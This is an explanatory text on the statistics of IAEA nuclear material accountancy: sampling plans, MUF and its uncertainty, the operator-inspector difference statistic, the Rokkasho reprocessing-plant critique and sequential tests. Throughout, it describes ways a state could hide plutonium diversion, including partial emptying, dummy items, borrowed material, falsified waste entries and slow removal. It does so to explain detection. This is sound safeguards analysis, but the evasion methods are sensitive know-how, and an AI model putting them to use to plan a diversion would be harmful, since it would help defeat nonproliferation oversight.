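Inspectors seldom have time to measure everything on the operator's list. They divide the items into strata, or groups of similar items, with cans of plutonium oxide in one group and drums of scrap in another. The items in a group contain roughly equal amounts of nuclear material and can be measured with the same instruments. Inspectors then choose at random which items in each group to check. If they took every fifth can from a starting point that the operator could predict, the operator could empty the cans in between without being caught.

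The number they need follows from a short calculation. Suppose a group has N containers, somebody has emptied d of them, and inspectors check n. The inspectors miss the diversion only if all the empty containers are among the N − n that they leave alone. For the first empty container, the chance of this is (N − n)/N. If inspectors have missed that one, the chance that they also miss the second is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all d:

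P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1)

If d is small compared with N, the factors are nearly equal, and the product is close to:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

Inspectors choose the risk of a miss that they will accept, β, and solve for n:

**n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))**

They find d by dividing the amount they want to detect by the amount in each container, and round both d and n up.

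If a store has 200 containers that hold 2 kg of plutonium each, a diverter has to empty four to get 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity. For a 10 percent risk of missing all four, β is 0.1 and its fourth root is 0.562, so n is 200 × 0.438, or 87.5, and inspectors check 88. The exact product gives a 90.4 percent chance of finding at least one empty container. Checking 87 would have been enough, because the approximation errs on the side of checking too many.

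The IAEA commonly plans for a detection chance of 20, 50 or 90 percent, which in this store means checking 11, 32 or 88 containers. Reaching 90 percent takes many more checks because only four containers are empty. Smaller containers make the inspectors' job easier because a diverter has to empty more of them to get the same amount. In a statistics manual, the IAEA (1982) gives the example of 360 items of mixed uranium and plutonium powder, each containing 0.375 kg of plutonium. A diverter would have to empty at least 22 to get 8 kg, and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those by checking 48 items.

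Taking a little from several groups does not improve a diverter's chance of escaping detection. Suppose a state has two such stores, inspectors check 88 containers in each, and the state empties two in each store instead of four in one. The chance that inspectors miss the diversion in either store alone rises to about 31 percent, but the chance that they miss it in both is 0.31 × 0.31, again about 10 percent. The IAEA's manual proves this for any division of the target amount among groups, so inspectors can plan the checks for each group as though all the missing material came from it.

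### Containers that are only partly empty

The calculation so far assumes that the diverter empties containers completely. A diverter who takes less from each must tamper with more of them, so inspectors are more likely to pick one that has been tampered with, but the smaller loss is harder to detect. The table shows the effect for a diversion of 8 kg from the same 200 containers.

| Plutonium taken from each container | Containers affected | Containers to check for a 90 percent chance |
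|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 51 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 22 |
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 12 |

Safeguards staff call a shortage a defect, and the IAEA distinguishes three sizes. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing. In a partial defect, a fraction is missing. A bias defect is a small shortage, regardless of how accurate the instrument that finds it is.

A crude test is enough to detect gross defects. The IAEA's manual mentions tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right, which should reveal whether it is less than half full. Tipping would not detect a can filled with something equally heavy, so inspectors checking plutonium need at least a radiation measurement.

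To detect partial defects, inspectors need a more precise instrument, but they use it on fewer containers. Suppose they have a quick counter with an uncertainty of 5 percent. The manual suggests relying on it only to detect shortages of more than four times its uncertainty, in this case shortages above 20 percent, or 0.4 kg. A diverter who knows this may take just under 0.4 kg from each of about 20 containers. Inspectors can respond by using the counter on all 88 containers and a more precise method on 22 of those. The IAEA calls this a nested plan, and it is meant to minimize the number of slow, precise measurements.

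The sample size also assumes that inspectors recognise a defect whenever they measure one. If they recognised an emptied container only four times out of five, the chance of detection with 88 checks would fall from 90 percent to about 82 percent. Once they find a defect, they can draw a further sample to learn how widespread the defects are.

A diverter could instead take 40 grams from each of the 200 containers. Every container that inspectors picked would then be short by only 2 percent, which one measurement might not distinguish from ordinary error. Inspectors therefore have to compare their results with the operator's across many containers and see whether the operator's figures are consistently higher. More measurements reduce the random error in that comparison but do not remove a systematic error, so even checking the whole store might not show whether material is missing.

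### Dummies and borrowed material

A state can defeat a count more directly by replacing the missing material. If it refills an emptied can with another powder of the same weight and leaves the tag in place, the count, labels and weights will all match the records.

Inspectors detect dummy items by measuring properties that are hard to copy. A filler can easily match the weight of plutonium, but matching its neutrons as well would take a neutron source inside the can, which the gamma spectrum could reveal. For uranium, inspectors also measure the enrichment to detect whether natural uranium has been substituted for enriched. They can scan a new fuel rod from end to end to see whether pellets fill its whole length. Spent fuel in a storage pool makes the surrounding water glow blue, and inspectors can view this glow from above through a special viewer to tell irradiated fuel from other objects.

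These measurements are useful only if the operator cannot influence them. The IAEA brings or installs its own instruments, and it can also test the operator's equipment with its own reference standards. Inspectors protect samples on the way to the laboratory so that the operator cannot switch them.

Better instruments help less against borrowing because the borrowed material is real. Suppose two plants each list 200 containers holding 2 kg of plutonium apiece, and the state has removed four containers from the first plant. It brings over four from the second plant before inspectors arrive at the first, then returns them before inspectors visit the second. Inspectors could measure all 200 containers on both visits and find nothing wrong, so the sample-size formula offers no protection either.

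Advance notice gives a state time to arrange such a loan. INFCIRC/153 requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's elsewhere. It also lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice.

Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at the same time, or close enough together that nobody can move the material between visits. The state then has only 396 containers to show instead of 400, so one plant must be short. The IAEA uses simultaneous inspections for plants of the same type, such as reactors that burn the same kind of fuel, and for plants linked in one fuel cycle. Staff could also move a can from room to room within a single plant, ahead of the inspectors. Seals and cameras help inspectors make sure that they count each can only once.

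At fuel factories, the IAEA can replace simultaneous visits with short-notice inspections on random dates. The operator keeps sending current figures to an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors compare them with what is in the plant. An operator who relied on borrowed material would have to keep it on site all the time, which would leave the lending plant short whenever inspectors went there. But this works only if inspectors can visit the lender. A state with a secret stock of plutonium could borrow from it without any declared plant showing a deficit.

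## Deciding whether a discrepancy means a loss

The plutonium fuel plant had a MUF of 0.8 kg in its ordinary year and 8.8 kg in the year of the theft. To interpret either figure, an accountant has to know how far measurement errors alone could push MUF from zero. The usual measure is σMUF, the standard deviation MUF would have if measurement error were its only cause.

The IAEA's 1982 statistics manual defines an error as the difference between a measured value and the true one. A typing slip is a mistake, because it makes the reported value differ from the measured one. σMUF covers errors, but not mistakes or powder that staff failed to find in the ducts. Either can produce a large MUF when nobody has stolen anything.

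### From one can to the whole balance

In the earlier example, staff found 2.00 kg of plutonium in a can by multiplying 2.28 kg of powder by a plutonium content of 87.7 percent. The scale may be slightly off, the sample may not quite match the rest of the powder, and the laboratory may analyse it imperfectly. Suppose these three errors have standard deviations of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2 percent. If they are independent, their squares add:

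√(0.05² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.29 percent, or about 6 grams of plutonium

Sampling and laboratory errors account for nearly all of this. A perfect scale would lower the total only to 0.28 percent, so an operator who wants more accurate accounts should improve sampling and laboratory analysis first.

Adding up many cans is harder, because random and systematic errors accumulate differently. Take a store of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. If every measurement has a random error of 1 percent, or 20 grams, the errors partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of cans:

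20 g × √200 = 283 g

Suppose the instrument also has a systematic error of 0.5 percent, or 10 grams a can. It is the same for every can, so nothing cancels:

10 g × 200 = 2,000 g

The systematic error is half the size of the random error for a single can, but seven times as large for the store. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, therefore insist on estimating the two separately. An accountant who knew only the combined error of one can could not work out the error of the total.

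Some systematic errors last only until someone recalibrates the instrument. Suppose the fuel plant's 400 kg of receipts carry a systematic error of 0.35 percent. If the error stays the same all year, it amounts to 1.4 kg. If staff recalibrate every month and each calibration introduces an independent error, the twelve errors partly cancel and the total falls to about 0.4 kg.

The accountant then combines the four terms of the balance. If the standard deviations are 1.4 kg for receipts, 1.3 kg for shipments and 0.4 kg for each inventory, and the errors are independent:

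σMUF = √(1.4² + 1.3² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = 2.0 kg

The errors add in this way even though MUF subtracts two of the terms, because an error in a shipment is as likely to raise MUF as to lower it. An error that several terms share does not add this way. If the plant weighed everything on one scale that read 0.1 percent too high, receipts and shipments would each be about 0.4 kg too high, and the two errors would almost cancel in MUF. But the plant weighs powder as it arrives and scans finished rods as they leave, so little of the error cancels.

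### Where to set the alarm

If nothing is missing and the instruments have no uncorrected bias, the average MUF over many periods is zero. Individual results scatter around zero in a roughly normal distribution. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, explains that statisticians assume this distribution because MUF adds up many separate measurements.

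The accountant chooses a threshold and raises an alarm if MUF exceeds it. In a normal distribution, 5 percent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 1.645σMUF gives a false alarm in 5 percent of periods with no loss. At the fuel plant, where σMUF is 2 kg, the threshold is about 3.3 kg.

Suppose that an amount L is missing. The bell curve keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to L. The test misses the loss only if measurement errors pull MUF back below the threshold. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, then:

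P(alarm) = Φ(L/σ − 1.645)

For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the bracket has to equal 1.645, because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point. So L/σ − 1.645 = 1.645, which gives:

**L = 3.29σ**

Half of this distance limits false alarms when nothing is missing, and the other half limits the chance that measurement error hides a theft. A loss equal to the alarm threshold, 1.645σ, would trigger the alarm only half the time.

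At the fuel plant, 3.29σ is 6.6 kg, which is less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. A loss of 8 kg is four standard deviations, so the chance of an alarm is Φ(2.355), or 99 percent. If no material were lost, measurement error would produce a MUF of 0.8 kg or more in about a third of years, and a MUF of 8.8 kg or more in about five years in a million.

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is only 5 percent. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 yearly balances from plants like this one, and in ten of them somebody has taken 8 kg. The test catches all or nearly all of the ten, but it also raises about 50 false alarms among the 990 balances with no theft, so about five in six alarms are false. If theft is rarer, a larger share of alarms is false. An alarm is therefore a reason to recheck the ledger and look for hold-up before anyone talks about theft.

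Accountants can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. According to Burr and colleagues, they usually set it between 2σ and 3σ. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate, which corresponds to 2.33σ in a test for losses alone. Inspectors can also test for gains, since unrecorded material in the stock could hide a later theft.

All these percentages depend on a good estimate of σMUF. Analysts can estimate it from an instrument's known sources of error or from the scatter in real inspection results. The second method often gives a larger figure, and metrologists call the unexplained difference "dark uncertainty". For gamma-ray measurements of drums of uranium oxide, Burr and colleagues report random errors of up to about 1 percent by the first method and 2 to 4 percent by the second.

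If the fuel plant's true σMUF were 4 kg but its accountant believed it was 2 kg, the plant would have false alarms in 21 percent of years without a loss, instead of 5 percent. A state planning a diversion would want inspectors to overestimate σMUF. If it persuaded them that σMUF was 4 kg when it was really 2 kg, they would set the threshold at 6.6 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would fall from 99 to 76 percent. The IAEA therefore makes its own estimate of σMUF from past pairs of operator and inspector measurements. It also compares σMUF with the values it expects for each type of plant.

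### The accuracy the IAEA expects

The expected values, which the IAEA calls international standards of accountancy, give the standard deviation of a balance as a percentage. The last column of the table shows the most material that can pass through a plant in one balance period before the chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity falls below 95 percent. It is calculated by dividing one significant quantity by 3.29 times the percentage. The calculation treats the percentage as a share of throughput and, for uranium, assumes that the same percentage applies to the uranium-235.

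| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | Largest throughput for 95 percent detection |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11.4 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 243 kg of plutonium |

The fuel plant handles 400 kg a year. At 0.5 percent of that, its σMUF is 2 kg, as in the error calculation above. This is just within the plant's limit.

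The IAEA also expects a measurement uncertainty of 4 percent for a separate scrap store and 25 percent for a separate waste store. If these percentages apply to the stock, a scrap store reaches the limit at about 61 kg of plutonium and a waste store at less than 10 kg.

Operators established these figures in practice in the 1970s, and the IAEA considers them achievable in normal operation. They are not measurements of any particular plant, and a modern plant may do better. But the limit depends on percentages, so it rises with the amount of material a plant handles, while the significant quantity is a fixed weight. Accountancy therefore becomes less sensitive as a plant gets bigger, even if every instrument works as intended.

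### Miller's calculation for Rokkasho

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this arithmetic to the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. The Nuclear Control Institute published his paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) that Miller used the IAEA's expected uncertainty of 1 percent and assumed one physical inventory a year.

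The plant's design capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contain about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. One percent of that gives a σMUF of about 75 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives Miller's result of 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

The alarm would sound at a MUF of 1.645σ, or about 123 kg, and a true loss of 246 kg would set it off 95 percent of the time. Lyman describes 246 kg as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could conclude with 95 percent certainty that it had happened, which is slightly too strict. The correction does not help inspectors much, since 123 kg is still about 15 significant quantities.

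The chance of detecting a single significant quantity is worse than Miller's figure suggests. A loss of 8 kg is only 0.107 standard deviations, so:

P(alarm) = Φ(0.107 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.538) = 6.2 percent

The chance of an alarm is 5 percent when nothing is missing. Taking a bomb's worth of plutonium would raise it to 6.2 percent. The next table shows that other alarm thresholds do not help.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | 8 kg detected at the fuel plant | 8 kg detected at Rokkasho |
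|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645σ | 5% | 99% | 6.2% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 98% | 2.9% |
| 2.33σ | 1% | 95% | 1.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 84% | 0.19% |

Lyman would rather have more false alarms. The IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation set the usual targets of 90 to 95 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms in the 1970s. He argues that people have accepted stricter airport screening since the attacks of September 2001 and should accept the same for plutonium. His argument is reasonable for a plant like the fuel factory, where a lower threshold would catch smaller thefts without too many false alarms, but it doesn't work for a yearly balance at Rokkasho. To detect a loss of 8 kg there with 95 percent probability, inspectors would have to set the threshold at minus 115 kg, which means raising an alarm even when the plant appeared to have gained 100 kg. They would raise false alarms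 in 94 percent of the years when nothing was missing.

Better measurements would help, but they would have to be far better. If the true uncertainty were 0.5 percent, σMUF would be about 37 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would rise from 6.2 to only 7.6 percent. To reach 95 percent, the plant would have to measure its yearly balance with an uncertainty of about 0.03 percent, 31 times smaller than the IAEA expects.

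Rokkasho has not yet completed a full year of operation that could test the calculation. It was in start-up testing when Lyman wrote, and in August 2024 its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed completion again, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, so Miller's method still gives 246 kg.

The unchanged 1 percent is weak evidence that measurements had hardly improved since 1990, though Lyman thought it was perhaps the best sign of this. The IAEA regularly updates its target values for individual measurements, but it describes the 1 percent as a figure established in the 1970s, which could have stayed in the glossary while laboratories improved. The real σMUF at Rokkasho could be well below 75 kg, but it would have to fall to 2.4 kg for a yearly balance to meet the goal.

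### Hiding a loss in the errors or in the records

Everything so far assumes that the books are honest and that the diverter relies on measurement error to hide the loss. The IAEA calls this method "diversion into MUF". Someone who took 8 kg from the fuel plant this way would run a high risk of detection. At Rokkasho, with a measurement error of 1 percent, Miller's figure, a state that took 75 kg in a year would set off the alarm only about a quarter of the time.

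A diverter can hide a loss by falsifying entries that inspectors find hard to check, such as measured discards, transfers to waste, nuclear loss and corrections to earlier declarations. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners". Suppose the fuel plant's operator takes 8 kg and reports 6 kg of it as waste. MUF falls from 8.8 to 2.8 kg, below the 3.3 kg threshold. False entries are easier to hide in waste because even honest measurements of it are poor.

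The other method is to falsify the records, for example by leaving a can's old weight on the list after taking plutonium from it. The IAEA calls this "diversion into D", after the statistic that can reveal it. It doesn't change MUF, so a test of MUF would not detect it even if σMUF were zero.

A state can also hide a loss in the shipper/receiver differences between two plants. Inspectors test these differences against their own standard deviation, as they test MUF.

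Burr and colleagues point out that international safeguards, unlike domestic ones, have to consider that an operator might alter its own accounts. The operator supplies every number in MUF, so the IAEA cannot rely largely on the MUF test the way a national authority that trusts its operators can.

### Comparing two sets of measurements

Inspectors look for false records by measuring some of the items themselves and subtracting their results from the operator's. They average the differences in a group of similar items and multiply by the number of items in the group. The result is the difference statistic, D:

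**D = number of items × average (operator's value − inspector's value)**

In the earlier example of a store of 200 cans, a diverter took 40 grams from each 2 kg can, or 8 kg in all. The 2 percent shortage was too small to stand out in any single can. If inspectors measure 20 cans and find them 40 grams short on average, D is 200 × 0.04 kg, or 8 kg.

To judge that figure, the inspectors need its standard deviation, σD. Each difference contains both the operator's error and the inspector's. Suppose the combined error is 1 percent random and 0.5 percent systematic. The random part of σD is 200 × 20 g / √20, or 0.9 kg, and the systematic part is 200 × 10 g, or 2.0 kg. Combined, σD is 2.2 kg. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the inspectors have a 98 percent chance of detecting the diversion by measuring only 20 cans.

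Measuring all 200 cans would raise this chance to 99 percent. If the systematic error were 2 percent instead, as large as the shortage, the chance would be 26 percent whether inspectors measured 20 cans or 200. They would do better to spend the extra time calibrating their instruments. Most of the error in D usually comes from the inspectors' measurements, because operators often send samples to a laboratory, while inspectors bring portable detectors into rooms where conditions vary and the containers may differ from those used for calibration.

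D is a poor way to detect a few empty cans. If the diverter had emptied four cans, a random sample of 20 would have had only a 35 percent chance of including any of them. Inspectors find such cans by checking more items with a quick test, as in the sampling plans described earlier. They need D to detect small shortages spread over many items.

For the whole balance, inspectors add up the differences from each group, giving each one the sign that its term has in MUF. An operator who overstates the ending inventory or the shipments therefore produces a negative D. In the earlier example, the operator listed 124.2 kg when only 116.2 kg was left. If the inspectors measured perfectly, D would be −8 kg. Subtracting it from MUF brings back the missing amount:

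MUF − D = 0.8 − (−8.0) = 8.8 kg

The IAEA calls MUF − D the inspector's estimate of MUF, because it is the balance calculated with the inspectors' figures in place of the operator's. It has a smaller standard deviation than D because the operator's measurement errors appear in both MUF and D and cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the inspectors' own errors.

Suppose σMUF at the fuel plant is 2 kg and the inspectors' errors alone would give the balance a standard deviation of 3 kg. D contains both sets of errors, so σD is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 kg, while MUF − D has a standard deviation of 3 kg. The table shows how often each test would detect an 8 kg diversion if its false-alarm rate were 5 percent.

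| How the operator hides 8 kg | Test on MUF | Test on D | Test on MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in measurement error | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| Half in measurement error, half in false records | 64% | 30% | 85% |
| All in false records | 5% | 72% | 85% |

The operator can defeat either of the first two tests by choosing the right method, and the 5 percent in those rows is only the false-alarm rate. Falsifying the records does not change MUF − D, but the inspectors' measurements are less precise, so MUF − D is weaker than MUF against a diverter who leaves the records unaltered. Using all three tests makes sense, but it gives an operator who has diverted nothing more chances to fail one. Separate tests on MUF and D at 5 percent each would raise a false alarm nearly 10 percent of the time, and the IAEA's 1982 manual includes a table of significance levels for inspectors who use the two together.

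The 85 percent also assumes that inspectors have measured every important part of the balance. If they have measured nothing in a group, they use the operator's figure for it. If they never checked the fuel plant's shipments, the false entry of 403.0 kg would go into their own estimate unchanged. D would be zero, and MUF − D would be 0.8 kg. Inspectors have to measure shipments before the rods leave the plant, because by the end of the year the rods are already in another plant or another country.

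The inspectors' measurements must also be independent of the operator. Lyman objects that the IAEA, partly to save money, agreed to share the on-site laboratory at Rokkasho with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. If an operator could alter the inspectors' results to match its false records, D would stay near zero however many samples the inspectors took.

### Standards to meet or guides for planning

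Miller and the IAEA agree on the formula for 3.29σ but differ over what should follow when a plant is too large to meet the goal of detecting 8 kg. Miller thought it reasonable to treat the detection goals as performance criteria, and so to judge safeguards ineffective if they cannot meet them. He was concerned about the credibility of international inspection. He also wanted national accounting systems strict enough to deter thieves inside the plant, who would need less than 246 kg.

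Lyman goes further and wants zero tolerance for diversion, because a terrorist group might want only one or two weapons and political pressure would not make it return the material. If large plants cannot meet that standard, he thinks it is doubtful that anyone can safeguard commercial reprocessing.

For a time the IAEA openly used a looser standard. According to Lyman, it accepted that large plants could not meet the 8 kg goal and adopted an "accountancy verification goal" based on what the measurements at each plant could detect, calculated with the same 3.29 formula. Its 1991 inspection criteria did not include the term. Some people saw the omission as a move to a stricter standard. Lyman suspects that it also hid how poor the results were. Both readings are possible, since dropping the looser goal did not improve the measurements.

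The IAEA's definitions treat the numbers mainly as planning tools. In its 2022 glossary, the significant quantity helps set the inspection goal, and detection time helps inspectors decide how often to visit. Material accountancy is used alongside seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design. INFCIRC/153 also partly supports this view, because it requires a plant's measurement system to meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality. According to the glossary, those standards include the expected uncertainties for each type of plant, so a plant of Rokkasho's size could meet the 1 percent standard with a σMUF of 75 kg.

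The planning view is hard to reconcile with another definition in the same glossary. The quantity part of an inspection goal covers the work the IAEA must do to conclude that nobody has diverted "1 significant quantity (SQ) or more" during a balance period. A balance with a 6 percent chance of detecting that amount cannot support this conclusion, so the other measures must support it. Inspectors can estimate the chance that a camera or a surprise visit will reveal a particular kind of misuse, but only if they have thought of that misuse first. Relying on these measures therefore loses the special advantage of a material balance, which does not depend on guessing how material might be diverted.

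Lyman found no account of the Rokkasho system that claimed it could meet the detection goals, and he concluded that the IAEA was probably unconvinced. The absence of such a claim in published papers is weak evidence, though he adds that private communications pointed the same way. The IAEA now sets performance targets in its plan for each state. Its glossary gives the example of a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. That is very close to what Miller wanted, but the plans are internal, so outsiders still cannot see what probability the IAEA has chosen for Rokkasho or whether it expects to reach it.

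Miller has the better case on the statistics. An agency that reports no significant quantity missing should be able to state its chance of detecting such a loss, and for a yearly balance at a plant of Rokkasho's size that chance is close to the false-alarm rate. Seals, cameras and D can still reveal a diversion that MUF misses, so the inspection as a whole still has value. Miller also thought that operators could narrow the gap by closing balances every week instead of every year, since much less plutonium would pass through the plant in each period.

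## Finding losses sooner and catching slow removal

The weekly balances that Miller suggested would make a sudden loss easier to detect, because each balance would contain much less measurement error. At Rokkasho's design capacity of 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, about 144 kg would pass through the plant in a week, and a 1 percent measurement error would be 1.44 kg. If throughput were the only source of error, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 3.29 times that amount, or about 4.7 kg, compared with 246 kg in a yearly balance.

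Lyman notes that a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including preparation, cleanout and checking discrepancies, so a plant that did one every week would never produce anything. In near-real-time accountancy, staff instead measure or estimate the material in the process while the plant keeps running, and close a balance every few days or weeks.

### Estimating what is still in the process

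Some of the material in process is in tanks, where staff can measure the volume and take a sample. It is harder to measure the plutonium in columns where it passes continuously from one liquid to another. Pillay's manual suggests calculating the columns' contents with a model, from the flows and concentrations of the streams that enter and leave. The model must not estimate the contents by subtracting measured output from input, or it would count stolen plutonium as stock.

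These estimates add errors at both ends of the week. Suppose the plant has 50 kg in process and staff can estimate it to within 2 percent, or 1 kg. Then:

σMUF = √(1.44² + 1² + 1²) = 2.0 kg

The loss that inspectors can detect with 95 percent probability rises from 4.7 to 6.6 kg.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and the results are independent, a plant with no missing material has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, inspectors have to lower the weekly false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, which raises the threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.09σ. The chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg is then about 81 percent, which is below the usual target but far higher than the 6.2 percent for a yearly balance.

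*Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) gives a fuller calculation for a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. The table shows the chance that inspectors would detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium in a single balance, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Part of the plant | 7-day balance | 30 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
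| Cutting and dissolving the fuel | 64% | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| Chemical separation | 97% | 82% | 25% | 20% |
| Plutonium store, holding 9.9 tonnes | 26% | 24% | 17% | 13% |
| Plutonium store, holding 1 tonne | 99% | 90% | 26% | 15% |

Shorter accounting periods hardly help in the full store, because most of the error comes from measuring the stock rather than the flow. Hakkila and colleagues therefore recommended keeping less plutonium in storage. They thought near-real-time accountancy would need few measurements beyond those already planned for the plant's process control and ordinary accounting.

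The study's figures assume that inspectors have valid data about as precise as the operator's. The yearly figures also look optimistic. Under the simple test described earlier, a 20 percent chance of detecting 8 kg implies a σMUF of about 10 kg. The storage figures imply that the plant would process about 50 kg of plutonium a day, so 10 kg is less than 0.1 percent of a year's throughput. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent. Even with such good measurements, the study concluded that slow diversion from the separation area and the store remained a problem.

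Lyman doubts that near-real-time accountancy works as well in practice as in theory. The operator of THORP, a British reprocessing plant, had called its system fully operational in 2001, yet a large leak there later went unnoticed for months.

Dividing the plant into smaller accounting units, each covering one process step, helps staff locate a loss. It also makes small losses easier to detect, because the measurement errors in one unit are smaller than those of the whole plant. In an example from Pillay's manual, a uranium conversion plant has a σMUF of about 100 kg for a quarterly balance. A loss of 51 kg would trigger the plant's alarm, set at two standard deviations, less than 7 percent of the time. But if the loss came from the blending and packaging line, where σMUF is only 2.55 kg a day, daily balances would reveal it about 45 percent of the time.

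### Why slow removal is harder to detect

Someone who takes 8 kg of plutonium over a year needs to remove only 0.15 kg a week. The weekly throughput error is 1.44 kg, so each week's loss is 0.107 standard deviations, the same as the ratio of 8 kg to the yearly error of 75 kg. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, each weekly test therefore has the same 6.2 percent chance of an alarm as the yearly test.

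The obvious remedy is to add up the weekly results into a running total, which safeguards staff call cumulative MUF. After 52 weeks it equals the yearly MUF, because each week's ending inventory is also the next week's beginning inventory and cancels out. Weekly accounting therefore cannot make the yearly total more precise. The total's precision depends on whether the errors change from week to week, as the next table shows for an 8 kg loss and throughput errors alone.

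| Behaviour of the 1 percent weekly error | σ of the yearly total | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Independent each week | 10 kg | 19% |
| A constant part of 0.3 percent, the rest independent | 25 kg | 9% |
| Constant all year | 75 kg | 6.2% |

The errors add up over the weeks as they did over the cans in the earlier example, to 1.44 × √52 = 10.4 kg if they are independent and 1.44 × 52 = 75 kg if they are constant. The middle row shows how much a small constant error increases the total. Recalibrating instruments during the year does not help if the new calibration repeats the old error, which can happen if staff use the same faulty reference standard.

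### Testing a sequence of balances

Cumulative MUF has another weakness when a theft begins late. If the theft starts in week 40, the total already contains 39 weeks of measurement error, which can hide the first few weeks of loss. Statisticians have therefore developed sequential tests, which inspectors apply after every balance to look for a change in the results.

Before using such a test, an analyst has to deal with the links between successive balances. If staff overstate the stock on Friday by 1 kg, this week's MUF is 1 kg too low and next week's is 1 kg too high. A scale that always reads high has a different effect, because it shifts every balance in the same direction. Pillay's manual removes both kinds of link by predicting each MUF from the earlier ones, on the assumption that nothing is missing, and keeping only the part that the prediction missed:

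**x = (MUF − predicted MUF) / standard deviation of the prediction error**

If there is no loss and the analyst has estimated the errors correctly, the values of x are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

On the blending line, this gradually reduces the effect of a steady loss on x. Daily MUF has a variance of 6.50 kg², and any two days have a covariance of 2.02 kg² because they share some errors. Suppose MUF is 2.55 kg on the first day, so x is 1. The prediction for the second day is 2.02/6.50 × 2.55, or 0.79 kg. If MUF is 2.55 kg again, only 1.76 kg of it is unexpected. The prediction error has a standard deviation of 2.42 kg, so x is 0.73. A third identical result gives an x of 0.57. Each repetition is weaker evidence of a loss because an instrument with a constant error would produce the same series.

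The analyst can now apply Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which manufacturers use for quality control. It keeps a score, P, that starts at zero and changes with each balance:

**new P = old P + x − k, or zero if that is negative**

The constant k is a small allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. An alarm sounds when P exceeds a threshold, h. In the example below, k is 0.5 and h is 3.

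| Balance | x | Score P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.1 (alarm) |

No single result here exceeds 1.645, so a 5 percent test on each balance would have raised no alarm. In a running total, the apparent gain in the second balance would offset the later losses, but the reset to zero prevents this. A low k makes the test better at detecting small, long-lasting losses, and a higher k suits larger, shorter ones. Most users choose a k between 0.3 and 0.5.

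Pillay's manual reports a simulation of this test on the blending line, with 60 working days between cleanouts. A thief takes 2.55 kg of uranium a day from day 11 to day 30, or 51 kg in all. With k at 0.5 and h at 7.44, the chance of a false alarm over the 60 days would be about 0.5 percent if nothing were stolen. The test raised an alarm within ten days of the start of the theft in about 21 percent of 10,000 simulated runs, later in another 23 percent, and never in 55 percent.

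The effect of repetition explains most of these misses. Without random error, x would fall from 1.16 on the first day of the theft to 0.46 on the last, and the score would peak at about 4.3, well short of 7.44, so the test catches the theft only if random errors push the score higher. A thief who began on the first day after the cleanout would be even harder to catch, because there would be no results from before the theft for comparison and the score would peak at only 0.8.

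Page's test is also slow to react to a sudden loss if the threshold is this high. If the score starts at zero, a loss has to be about 10.3 standard deviations to have a 99 percent chance of raising an alarm immediately. At Rokkasho, with a weekly σMUF of 1.44 kg and the same thresholds, this would be about 15 kg. It therefore makes sense to keep the ordinary test on each balance alongside Page's test, and to set the thresholds so that together they do not raise too many false alarms.

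In *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, Avenhaus (1982) also describes a "power one" test, which compares the running total of x with a threshold that rises over time. The chance of a false alarm stays below a fixed limit however long the plant runs. A steady loss that continues indefinitely is certain to trigger an alarm eventually, provided it raises the average of x by a fixed amount. If part of the measurement error never changes, the weight of a constant loss shrinks towards zero, as on the blending line, and detection is no longer certain.

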